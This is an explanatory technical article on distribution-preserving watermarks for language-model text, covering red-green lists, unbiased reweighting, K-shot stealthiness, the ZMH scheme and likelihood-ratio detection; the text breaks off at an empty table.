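# Distribution-preserving text watermarks for language models and the K-shot stealthiness requirement

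## How can text carry a hidden mark without changing what the model tends to say?

A text watermark for a language model is a statistical signal that the model's provider hides in generated text and can later detect with a secret key. Providers want to trace machine-written essays, propaganda and spam without lowering the quality of the model's text. A distribution-preserving, or unbiased, watermark guarantees that quality is unchanged in the sense that every output, averaged over the possible keys, is exactly as probable as it was without the mark. K-shot stealthiness is a stricter requirement that K responses taken together be as probable as K independent responses from the unmarked model.

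The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an early prototype of such a watermark, which he had worked on at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), he recalls that OpenAI never deployed it, partly for fear of losing customers to a rival that didn't watermark its text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark of this kind that Google deployed to mark the text of its Gemini models.

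### Replacing the sampler's random numbers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the neural network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. Separate software, the sampler, picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The tokens can be laid out along a line from 0 to 1, each occupying a segment as long as its probability. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked three times in ten on average.

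The network does not depend on where the sampler's random number comes from. Aaronson proposed replacing it with a pseudorandom number, which a cryptographic function computes using a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers, but without it they are indistinguishable from random ones. The network's probabilities stay the same, and only the way the sampler uses them changes.

The sampler needs a new number for every token, and the detector must be able to recover each number from the finished text, so the secret key alone is not enough. Most schemes therefore also feed the function a context key, which is the last few tokens before the one the sampler is choosing. Dathathri and colleagues use the last four. The length is a compromise, because an attacker can work out the hidden rule from a one-token context key by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which, while with a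 five-token key, changing one word scrambles the computation for the next five tokens.

Combining the secret key with the context key gives the cipher for each token position. In some schemes the cipher is a single number between 0 and 1, and in others it is an ordering or colouring of the whole vocabulary. A reweighting rule then uses the cipher to turn the model's distribution into the one the sampler draws from. Some rules put all the probability on one token, while others only adjust the probabilities.

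### Testing for the mark

Detection is easiest to follow in the red-green list, the scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Here the cipher splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, holding a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The reweighting rule multiplies the probability of every green token by a factor e^δ, where δ is a positive constant, and rescales so that the total is again 1. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

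$$p_W(t) = \frac{e^{\delta}p(t)}{\sum_{\text{red}} p + e^{\delta}\sum_{\text{green}} p} \ \text{ if } t \text{ is green}, \qquad p_W(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{\text{red}} p + e^{\delta}\sum_{\text{green}} p} \ \text{ if } t \text{ is red.}$$

The key holder who later receives a suspicious text needs neither the model nor the prompt. From each run of tokens in the text he or she recomputes the cipher, looks up whether the next token was green, and counts. The count feeds a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that whoever wrote the text did so without knowledge of the key, in which case each token is green with probability γ, as if by the toss of a weighted coin. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the test statistic is

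$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25 should have contained 9 green tokens and contained 28. They put the probability of such an excess in unmarked text at about 6 in 100 trillion.

The choice of threshold depends on the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly calls watermarked. In theory, a threshold of z = 4 gives a rate of about 3 in 100,000. In *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the scheme DiPmark, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2024) checked the theory on 500 unmarked sentences. With the threshold set for a 10% rate, the z-test flagged 56 sentences when 50 were expected, a difference well within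 chance. With the threshold set for 1%, it flagged 12 when 5 were expected, which is harder to explain by chance. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the test's assumption that green counts follow a normal distribution. Their own test, which uses a conservative upper bound instead, flagged 13 sentences at the 10% setting and 4 at the 1% setting, but a stricter test also misses more marked text.

Repetition may also inflate the count of green tokens. The test treats each token as independent, but a phrase that recurs gets the same colour every time. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", every mention of "Barack Obama" in a human-written article adds a green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each such sequence only once. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) follows the same practice. In a report of 5,454 tokens, dropping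 every repeat of a four-token context left 5,223 positions to test.

Even an accurate false positive rate can be misleading when marked text is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one million documents, of which 0.1% carry a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 900 correct detections and 999 false alarms, so more than half of the documents it flags are unmarked. Researchers therefore usually fix a very low false positive rate first, then compare how much marked text each scheme catches at that rate.

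### Entropy, or room to hide

A watermark can only work where the model has a choice. After "Barack", the next token is almost certainly "Obama", whatever the cipher, and its appearance is no evidence of anything. The standard measure of how much choice there is is the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t).$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy of a choice between two tokens is 0.693 if they are equally likely, 0.056 if the odds are 99 to 1, and 0 if one of them is certain.

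Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B produced while reasoning about competition mathematics. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a coin toss. The uncertain tokens were often connectives such as "however" and "thus", while the near-certain ones completed words, code fragments or formulas. *WaterMod* (2025) reports higher average entropy for continuations of web text than for mathematical reasoning and code, so ordinary prose leaves more room for a watermark.

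Sampler settings also affect entropy. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, and the common top-k and top-p methods trim it further by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. *TTMark* (2026) names these settings as a main reason watermarks are harder to detect in deployment. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy.

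Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed this effect with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Their test detected 98.4% of roughly 500 marked texts of about 200 tokens each. When they excluded the quarter with the lowest entropy, using their own measure, which is broadly similar to H, the test detected all the rest. The texts it missed included passages in which the model had reproduced a memorised article almost word for word.

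### What bias is

The red-green list leaves an easily detected mark, but it changes what the model tends to write. These changes do not cancel out, even when γ is one half and every token is as likely to be green as red. Wu and colleagues show this with a vocabulary of two tokens, *a* with probability 0.99 and *b* with probability 0.01. One token is green and the other red, and either is equally likely to be the green one.

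Take δ = 2, so that e^δ is about 7.39. If *a* is green, its probability becomes

$$\frac{7.39 \times 0.99}{7.39 \times 0.99 + 0.01} \approx 0.9986.$$

If *b* is green, the probability of *a* becomes

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 7.39 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9305.$$

The average of the two is about 0.9646, below 0.99. Being green can barely raise the probability of *a*, which is already close to 1, but being red can lower it considerably. The probability of the unlikely token *b* rises from 1% to about 3.5%. In a text with a thousand such positions, the sampler would pick the unlikely token about 35 times instead of 10, and if *b* is a typing error or a wrong digit, readers will notice.

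The size of the bias depends on the distribution. It is zero when two tokens are equally probable, by symmetry, and when one token is certain, because there is no probability to shift. Between these cases, it is large enough to affect tests of quality. When Wu and colleagues applied the red-green list with δ = 2 to English-to-Romanian translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, fell from 21.8 to 19.4.

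### The unbiased condition

An unbiased reweighting rule is one for which the changes do cancel. Write P_M for the model's next-token distribution, θ for the cipher and P_W for the distribution after reweighting. The condition for a single token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[P_W(x \mid \text{context}, \theta)\big] = P_M(x \mid \text{context})$$

for every token x and every distribution that the model might produce. The expectation runs over ciphers, each weighted by how often the key and the hashing function generate it. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-token non-distortion and rank it as the weakest of several such guarantees; the stronger ones cover whole responses and collections of responses.

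The condition allows the mark to change the distribution at any particular position. Under any single cipher the distribution must change, or the detector would have nothing to find. *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a service that supplies random bits. The secret key is a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the marked service outputs the key. The key completely determines the output, but for a user who does not know the key and asks once, 0 and 1 are equally likely.

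*More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average of distributions is at least as large as the average of their entropies. Under an unbiased rule, the average distribution is the model's own, so the distributions under the individual ciphers have, on average, at most the model's entropy, and in practice less. The watermark is the extra predictability of the next token for someone who holds the key, compared with someone who knows only the model's distribution.

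Aaronson's own scheme satisfies the condition for real vocabularies. Its cipher is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one number r(t) for each token t. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*, the scheme chooses the token with the largest value of r(t)^(1/p(t)), which is also the token with the smallest value of −ln r(t) / p(t). If r(t) is uniform, this second quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p(t). Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates sum to 1, so token t is chosen with probability exactly p(t). *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) limits this exactness to positions whose context has not occurred before.

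The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and doesn't need the model's probabilities. In unmarked text, the values are independent of the tokens and average 0.5. In marked text, a chosen token of probability p has an average value of 1/(1 + p), which follows from the same waiting times. For an even choice between two tokens, that is 0.667, and a plain average of the values is expected to reach four standard deviations above chance after about 48 such tokens. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the overall average is only 0.507, and reaching the same threshold takes more than 24,000 tokens. Better scoring reduces the number of tokens needed, but no score can recover a signal from tokens that the model was certain to produce.

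In the two-token case, the red-green list lowers the averaged probability of *a* from 0.99 to 0.9646, while Aaronson's rule leaves it at 0.99. But under any one cipher, Aaronson's rule is more drastic, because it makes one token certain and the other impossible. The coin service has the same property, and a user can see it on the second request, when the service returns the same bit again.

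## What exactly does K-shot stealthiness require?

A user can expose the coin service only with a second request, so a watermark guarantee has to specify how much output it covers. Researchers have defined guarantees for one token, one whole response, and K responses taken together.

### From one token to one response

The model's probability of answering a prompt *a* with the tokens x₁, …, xₙ is a product of next-token probabilities:

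$$P_M(x_{1:n}\mid a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_M(x_i\mid a,x_{1:i-1}).$$

In marked text, each position i has its own cipher θᵢ. The watermark is unbiased for a whole response if, for every possible text,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_W(x_i\mid a,x_{1:i-1},\theta_i)\Big]=P_M(x_{1:n}\mid a).$$

An unbiased reweighting rule gives each factor in this product the right average, but the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Hu and colleagues prove that the two are equal when the ciphers are independent.

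The proof considers one text at a time, such as a sentence of 20 tokens. Fixing the text fixes the model's distribution at every position, so the only random quantity left in the i-th factor is θᵢ. Because the θᵢ are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. Under the unbiased rule, each expectation equals the model's probability for that token, so their product is the model's probability for the sentence.

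Dependence between ciphers adds an error term. If two tokens share a cipher θ, then (leaving out the contexts)

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[P_W(x_1\mid\theta)\,P_W(x_2\mid\theta)\big]=P_M(x_1)\,P_M(x_2)+\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(P_W(x_1\mid\theta),P_W(x_2\mid\theta)\big).$$

Hu and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that writes fair random bits, with the same cipher at every position. If the cipher determines the bit, as in the coin service, every text is either all zeros or all ones. The text 00 has probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the covariance accounts for the difference. The text 01 never appears, although each bit on its own is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

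In practice, ciphers from different context keys behave as if independent, but a repeated key produces the same cipher again. To avoid reusing a cipher, the sampler usually keeps a history of contexts and does not apply the watermark when one repeats.

### From one response to K

The same problem arises between responses, and the coin service is its simplest case. A single answer is 0 with probability 1/2, like a fair bit. But the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and fixes every answer, so the probability that two answers are both 0 is

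$$\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0\cdot 0=\tfrac12,$$

where two fair bits would give 1/4. The answers 0 and 1 in succession have probability 0, again instead of 1/4. The two answers always agree, whereas two fair bits agree half the time. The service is thus 1-shot stealthy but not 2-shot stealthy.

Two matching answers are weak evidence of a mark, because a fair service produces them half the time. It produces ten matching answers only once in 512 trials on average, so ten are much stronger evidence.

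Hu and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition. They call a watermark n-shot-undetectable for a prompt *a* if, for any n texts x¹, …, xⁿ (the superscripts number the responses),

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_M(x^i\mid a)=\sum_{k}P(k)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_W(x^i\mid a;k).$$

The left side is the probability that n independent requests to the unmarked model return these texts. The right side is the probability of the same texts when the provider draws one key and generates all n responses with it. It multiplies the responses' probabilities under each key before averaging over keys, which keeps any correlation that the shared key creates. Averaging each response's probability over keys before multiplying would remove that correlation, and the coin service would pass.

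A watermark that meets the condition for n responses also meets it for any smaller number, because summing both sides of the equation over every possible last response gives the same equation for n − 1.

The formula assumes that all n requests use the same prompt and that the distribution of each response depends only on that prompt and the key. It therefore has no term for a record of earlier responses, although a watermarked service needs such a record to satisfy the equation for two or more responses. Hu and colleagues' algorithm does take a context history as an input.

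### The definition with prompts, history and messages

The term "K-shot stealthy" comes from *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's scheme, also called StealthInk, is a multi-bit watermark, which marks text as machine-written and also hides a message in it. The message might contain a user's ID, the time and the model version.

Let aᵏ be the k-th prompt, xᵏ the response to it, Mᵏ the hidden message and θᵏ the whole sequence of ciphers used in that response. The watermark is K-shot stealthy if

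$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta^{1:K},\,M^{1:K}}\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{K}P_W\big(x^k\mid a^k,M^k,\theta^k,a^{1:k-1},x^{1:k-1},M^{1:k-1}\big)\Big]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P_M(x^k\mid a^k).$$

Unlike Hu and colleagues' formula, this one allows the prompts to differ. Responses to different prompts can easily share four consecutive tokens, and therefore a context key, so a guarantee that covers only a single repeated prompt would miss some possible correlations.

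It also lets each response depend on the earlier prompts, responses and messages. A provider may therefore keep a history of contexts and stop watermarking in those that have already occurred. The right side has no such dependence, so the history may affect how the provider picks tokens, but the resulting texts must look like independent draws.

If the equality holds for every list of prompts and responses, it also covers a user who reads each answer before choosing the next prompt. Each conversation such a user could have is itself a fixed list of prompts and responses, so it is as probable under the watermarked model as under the unmarked one.

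Finally, the average runs over messages as well as ciphers. Jiang and colleagues argue that stealthiness is irrelevant for a single response with a given message, because nobody can infer a distribution from one output. They are mainly concerned with attackers. An attacker who knows the original model's probabilities could send the same prompt many times and compare those probabilities with how often each token comes first in the answers. A difference would reveal the watermark and might help the attacker forge it. Under K-shot stealthiness, K answers carry no information of this kind.

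### A sufficient condition and its gap

Jiang and colleagues give two premises that together guarantee K-shot stealthiness. One is that the ciphers are independent, and the other is that the watermark is unbiased for each token. Their proof extends the single-response argument to K responses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{k}\prod_{i}P_W(x_i^k\mid\cdot,\theta_i^k)\Big]
&=\prod_{k}\prod_{i}\mathbb{E}_{\theta_i^k}\big[P_W(x_i^k\mid\cdot,\theta_i^k)\big]\\
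&=\prod_{k}\prod_{i}P_M(x_i^k\mid a^k,x_{1:i-1}^k)\\
&=\prod_{k}P_M(x^k\mid a^k).
\end{aligned}$$

The dot stands for the prompt, the text so far, the message and the earlier exchanges. The first line uses independence to average each factor separately. The second uses the unbiased rule. Where the sampler left a repeated context unmarked, it uses the fact that the token was drawn from the model's own distribution. The third multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability of each whole response.

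The theorem as stated requires only that the ciphers θᵏ be independent, which could mean that the ciphers within each response are independent of one another. The proof also requires them to be independent across all K responses. Under the weaker reading, the coin service meets both premises, because each token is unbiased and each one-token answer uses only one cipher. It still fails at K = 2, because the second answer reuses the cipher of the first.

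For ZMH and DiPmark, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the provider must share one context history across all users' queries. StealthInk starts an empty history for each response, so a context key repeated from one response can produce the same cipher in the next. Jiang and colleagues therefore rely on the message to vary the reweighting. They encode the fastest-changing digits of a timestamp in the first tokens, so the response to the same prompt sent a moment later carries a different message.

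The proof does not show that changing the message can preserve K-shot stealthiness when ciphers recur, because it assumes that they don't. By the proof's second line, the unbiased rule has already produced the model's probabilities for any given message, so averaging over messages afterwards changes nothing. Message randomness could matter only if ciphers recurred.

### What one response already guarantees

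Although Jiang and colleagues set little store by the single-response guarantee, Hu and colleagues show that it has a useful consequence for quality. They call a watermark downstream-invariant if, for every function f that assigns a number to a text,

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_W(\cdot\mid a;k)}\big[f(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_M(\cdot\mid a)}\big[f(x)\big].$$

Let f be a function that assigns a number to a text, such as its BLEU score, its length or a rater's grade. The expected value of f is the sum of f(x) times the probability of x over all texts x. A 1-shot stealthy watermark leaves each of those probabilities unchanged on average, so the expected value is unchanged too. This rules out the kind of systematic loss that the red-green list caused in translation. The result doesn't require 2-shot stealthiness, and it holds even if users can discover the watermark by asking repeatedly.

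The expectation is also taken over the draw of the key, but a provider may use one key for a long time. Suppose f is the bit returned by the coin service. Its expected value is 1/2, the same as for a fair bit, but under any one key either every answer scores 0 or every answer scores 1. The average of 100 answers therefore has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for fair bits. A language model uses many ciphers in a long text, so its results would normally vary much less from key to key.

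Downstream invariance also does not cover scores that depend on several outputs at once. Suppose that 1 is the correct answer to a problem and a user makes two attempts. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 3/4 if the bits are independent and fair, but only 1/2 with the coin service. Diversity is another such score. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, gives the example of an image watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. Other keys would have to favour other subjects for each single picture to keep its original probability, but a user of a service with the dog key would still see only dogs.

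### Equality that no efficient test can refute

Cryptographers approach the problem through a different definition. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, imagine a test D with access to two services. The first is always the original model. The second is either the original model again or the watermarked one, and D outputs 1 or 0 as its verdict. The watermark is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time,

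$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{\mathrm{Model},\mathrm{Model}}\to 1\big]-\Pr\big[D^{\mathrm{Model},\mathrm{Wat}}\to 1\big]\Big|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the secret key, and "negligible" means shrinking faster than one over any polynomial in λ. The test D may send any prompts, and each prompt can depend on the previous answers. There is no preset number of queries, but the limit on D's running time also limits how many it can make.

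Undetectability is weaker than K-shot stealthiness because it allows small differences, and differences that only an impractically long computation could find. It is stronger than K-shot stealthiness for one fixed K because it covers any feasible number of queries. It also protects quality. As Zhao and colleagues point out, any efficiently computable measure of quality could serve as a test, including a measure that compares many responses. An undetectable watermark therefore cannot noticeably change the score on any such measure.

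The restriction to efficient tests is unavoidable if the number of queries has no fixed limit. In the full version of their paper, Christ and colleagues (2023) describe an attack on any watermark with a bounded key length and a negligible false positive rate. The attacker collects responses from the original model and the suspect service, then runs the detector on both collections with every possible key. If the service is watermarked, the detector with the true key will flag far more of the service's responses than the original model's. The number of responses needed grows in proportion to the key length. For the 1,024-bit key that Hu and colleagues use, and a detector that catches every marked response, the proof requires about 10,000 responses from each source. But the attacker would have to try 2¹⁰²⁴ keys, so the attack is infeasible in practice.

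Exact equality is possible if the number of responses is fixed in advance. Christ and colleagues note that the secret key can then be a long list of truly random values, each used only once. The definition of K-shot stealthiness is similarly idealised, because it averages over independent ciphers. In a real scheme, a function computes all the ciphers from one short key, so equality is guaranteed only in the sense that no efficient test can detect a difference.

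### One guarantee, several names

Dathathri and colleagues complain that "non-distortionary" and its variants have been given several different definitions. Their own terms specify whether the property holds for a single token, a single sequence or K sequences, where a sequence is one response. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024), Wu, Chen and colleagues, from the group behind DiPmark, instead call the levels step-wise, weakly and strongly distortion-free. Their strong version must hold for any number of responses.

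"Distortion-free" without a qualifier is the least reliable term. Zhao and colleagues use it for a guarantee about one response, and they define both an exact version and one limited to efficient tests. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses it for the counterpart of Christ and colleagues' undetectability in schemes with a public detection key. "Undetectable" is also ambiguous, because Hu and colleagues use it for exact equality.

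| What must match the unmarked model | Hu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, on key collisions | Dathathri and colleagues | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | unbiased reweighting | step-wise distortion-free | single-token non-distortion | unbiased or stealthy (Jiang and colleagues) |
| One response | one-shot-undetectable | weakly distortion-free | single-sequence non-distortion | distortion-free (Zhao and colleagues) |
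| K responses | n-shot-undetectable | strongly distortion-free, if true for every K | K-sequence non-distortion | K-shot stealthy (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Any feasible number of responses, judged by efficient tests | no separate term | no separate term | no separate term | undetectable (Christ and colleagues) |

The differences can lead to doubtful inferences. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) observes that any watermark with distortion is detectable, and infers that four earlier schemes are detectable. These include the red-green list and a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that takes its ciphers from a fixed list. Both are detectable, but for different reasons. The red-green list distorts the distribution of single tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme preserves the distribution of each response, and Christ and colleagues trace its detectability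 to correlations between responses.

Wu and colleagues classify Christ and colleagues' scheme as weakly but not strongly distortion-free. They describe a version in which the cipher depends only on the secret key and the token's position, so every response reuses the same ciphers. Christ and colleagues present that version as a first step that works for a single response. The scheme they prove undetectable also uses a stretch of randomly chosen text from each response to compute the later ciphers, which makes a repeat extremely unlikely. Its output distribution does not exactly equal the original model's, but the difference is too small for any efficient test to detect. Cryptographers still use this standard. For example, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) includes undetectability in its definition of a watermarking scheme.

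## How does ZMH mark text?

ZMH is Jiang and colleagues' name for the scheme of Zhengmian Hu and colleagues, apparently after Hu himself. Hu and colleagues submitted the work to a conference in May 2023, when most researchers believed that a stronger watermark must reduce text quality.

ZMH uses the last five tokens as its context key, computes its ciphers with the hash function SHA-256, and skips the watermark when a context key repeats. It differs from the red-green list mainly in the reweighting rule. Hu and colleagues offer two rules, δ-reweight and γ-reweight, whose names are unrelated to the red-green list's parameters δ and γ.

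### δ-reweight: the key picks the token

Under δ-reweight, the cipher is a single number between 0 and 1. The tokens occupy segments of that interval in a fixed order, and the cipher replaces the random number an ordinary sampler would use to pick a segment. This method is called inverse transform sampling.

Suppose the model can continue a text with three tokens, A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. A occupies the line from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, and C from 0.8 to 1. If the cipher is 0.62, B's probability becomes 1 and the other two become 0. The rule is unbiased because, for any distribution, a uniform random number lands in each token's segment with that token's original probability, which is 0.3 for B. The δ stands for "delta distribution", a distribution that puts all its probability on a single outcome.

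### γ-reweight: shuffle, cut and double

The cipher of γ-reweight is an ordering of the whole vocabulary. The sampler lays the tokens along the line in that order, discards everything to the left of the midpoint, and stretches the right half to fill the line again. A token entirely in the left half becomes impossible, and one entirely in the right half becomes twice as probable. A token that straddles the midpoint ends up with a probability equal to twice the length of its part in the right half.

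As a formula, let t₁, t₂, … be the tokens in their shuffled order θ, and let F(i) be the total probability of the first i tokens. The new cumulative probability is

$$A(i)=\max\big(2F(i)-1,\;0\big),$$

and the new probability of a token is the amount by which A rises at its position:

$$P_W(t_i\mid\theta)=A(i)-A(i-1).$$

Take the order C, A, B. The cumulative probabilities F are 0.2, 0.7 and 1, so A(i) is 0, 0.4 and 1. C therefore gets probability 0, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. A lay between 0.2 and 0.7 on the line, so it lost 0.3 to the cut and kept 0.2, which doubled to 0.4. Three tokens have six possible orders, all equally likely:

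| Order | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average over all orders reproduces the model's distribution exactly, though no single order does. Hu and colleagues prove this for every distribution by pairing each order with its reverse. Reversing the order mirrors the line, so any part of a token that was left of the midpoint is now right of it. Together, the two orders therefore keep each part of the token once. After doubling, the token's two new probabilities add up to twice the original, so their average is the original. The table shows this for the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, where A's new probabilities are 0 and 1.

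The red-green list also favours a random part of the vocabulary, but it splits the vocabulary by token count, regardless of probability, whereas γ-reweight cuts the line at half of the total probability. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the red-green list lowered the likelier token to 0.9646 on average. Under γ-reweight, that token has probability 0.98 in one order and 1 in the other, so its average stays at 0.99.

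### Scoring a text by likelihood ratio

To test a text, the provider recomputes the cipher at each position, runs the language model to get its next-token distribution, and applies the reweighting rule again. This gives two probabilities for the token that actually appears, one with the watermark and one without. The token's score is the logarithm of their ratio,

$$s_i=\log\frac{P_W(x_i\mid a,x_{1:i-1},\theta_i)}{P_M(x_i\mid a,x_{1:i-1})},$$

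where *a* is the prompt, and the score S of the text is the sum over its tokens. A classical theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, establishes that no other test catches more marked text at the same false positive rate, provided that both distributions are exactly right.

With the order C, A, B, the probability of B rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so B scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it appears. A falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and scores −0.22. Since γ-reweight never more than doubles a probability, no token can score above 0.69. Under δ-reweight, the chosen token has probability 1 and scores −log p, where p is its original probability, so a rare token scores much higher.

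*Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean score that marked text can reach. For any unbiased rule, this score equals the entropy of the model's distribution minus the average entropy that remains once the cipher is known. A rule reaches the maximum, the full entropy, only if the cipher fully determines the token, as with δ-reweight. The distribution over A, B and C has an entropy of 1.03, so δ-reweight scores 1.03 per token on average. γ-reweight leaves a 60–40 choice in four of the six orders, so its mean score is 0.58.

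He and colleagues also prove that the mean score determines how fast evidence accumulates. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. In a long text, each token divides it by roughly e raised to the power of the mean score. If every position offered the same choice between A, B and C, reaching a p-value of one in a million would take about 14 tokens with δ-reweight and 24 with γ-reweight.

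### One edited word

A single edited token can make the plain score minus infinity, however strong the evidence from the other tokens. In the order C, A, B, for example, the watermarked sampler cannot produce C, so the ratio for C is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If somebody edits the text so that C appears there, the total is minus infinity too.

An edit also changes the next five context keys, so the detector scores those five tokens with ciphers that weren't used to choose them. In the three-token example, a token chosen independently of the cipher has a 5 in 12 chance of being impossible under it, so the chance that at least one of the five is impossible would be about 93%. The risk is even higher under δ-reweight, because each cipher permits only one token.

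Hu and colleagues repair the score by allowing for a mismatch. They assume that the text follows some distribution Q′ near the watermarked one, where "near" means that no more than an amount d of probability has moved from some tokens to others. The parameter d, between 0 and 1, is the perturbation strength. They then look for the score with the highest average in the worst such case:

$$\max_{s}\ \min_{Q'}\ \sum_x Q'(x)\,s(x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_x P_M(x)\,e^{s(x)}\le 1.$$

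The method is called maximin because it maximises a minimum. To apply the solution, the detector computes the usual ratio, clamps it between a floor and a ceiling, and takes the logarithm. For the order C, A, B and d = 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 of probability from B, the token the watermark favours most, to C.

| Token | Unmarked probability | Marked probability | Plain score | Score with d = 0.1 |
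|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −∞ | −0.69 |

The repair slightly reduces the evidence from each occurrence of B, but it also limits the damage from an edit to C. Increasing d brings the floor and ceiling closer together until they meet, at which point every token scores zero.

The provider does not know how heavily someone has edited a text, so Hu and colleagues compute the total for each of eleven values of d, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and keep the highest total.

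### A limit on false alarms

The constraint in the maximin problem also limits the false positive rate. For text from the unmarked model, e raised to the score of the next token has an expected value of at most 1, whatever came before. With the plain score this follows directly, because

$$\sum_x P_M(x)\cdot\frac{P_W(x)}{P_M(x)}=\sum_x P_W(x)=1.$$

Each further token multiplies the expected value by at most 1, so for the whole text the expected value of e^S is at most 1 as well. Now suppose that S reached some threshold t with a probability greater than e^(−t). Those texts alone would contribute more than e^(−t) · e^t = 1 to the expected value, which is impossible because e^S is never negative. Hence

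$$P(S\ge t)\le e^{-t}.$$

Unmarked text could reach a score of t by chance at any of the eleven values of d tried, so the bound on the false positive rate becomes 11e^(−t). A score of 10 corresponds to a false positive rate below 0.0005, and a score of 20 to one below 3 in 100 million. Unlike the z-test for the red-green list, this calculation does not assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

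Hu and colleagues illustrate the method by asking OPT-6.7B what a watermark is. A 29-word answer marked with δ-reweight scored 75.9, which gives a bound of about 1 in 10³². A 53-word answer marked with γ-reweight scored 32.9, which gives a bound of about 6 in 10¹⁴. An unmarked answer scored 0.30, which gives a bound above 1 and so no evidence of a mark.

The proof covers text that the unmarked model wrote. For the plain score, the bound also holds for text by human writers, who have the most to fear from a false alarm. Because the rule is unbiased, any given token's probability averages P_M over the ciphers, so its ratio averages exactly 1, whoever wrote it. The product over a text also averages 1 if the detector counts each context key only once.

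Clipping the ratios invalidates this argument. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the rule is δ-reweight, and d is 0.1. When a human writer chooses the less likely token, e^s averages 1.3 over the ciphers instead of 1. The average score is still negative, about −0.25, so false alarms may still be rare, but the proof no longer limits them. The proof also fails to limit them when the detector uses the wrong model probabilities.

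### The detector needs the model and the prompt

Unlike the red-green test, the likelihood-ratio test requires the prompt, the temperature and the other settings used to generate the text, because both probabilities in the ratio come from the model. A provider testing an essay found online rarely has these. Hu and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as an empty prompt or, for a translation, the output translated back into the original language.

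They measured how much a mismatch reduces the evidence. For each row of the following table, they marked summaries of news articles under the same settings and changed one thing at detection. The figures are mean scores per token.

| Probabilities used by the detector | δ-reweight | γ-reweight |
|---|---|---|
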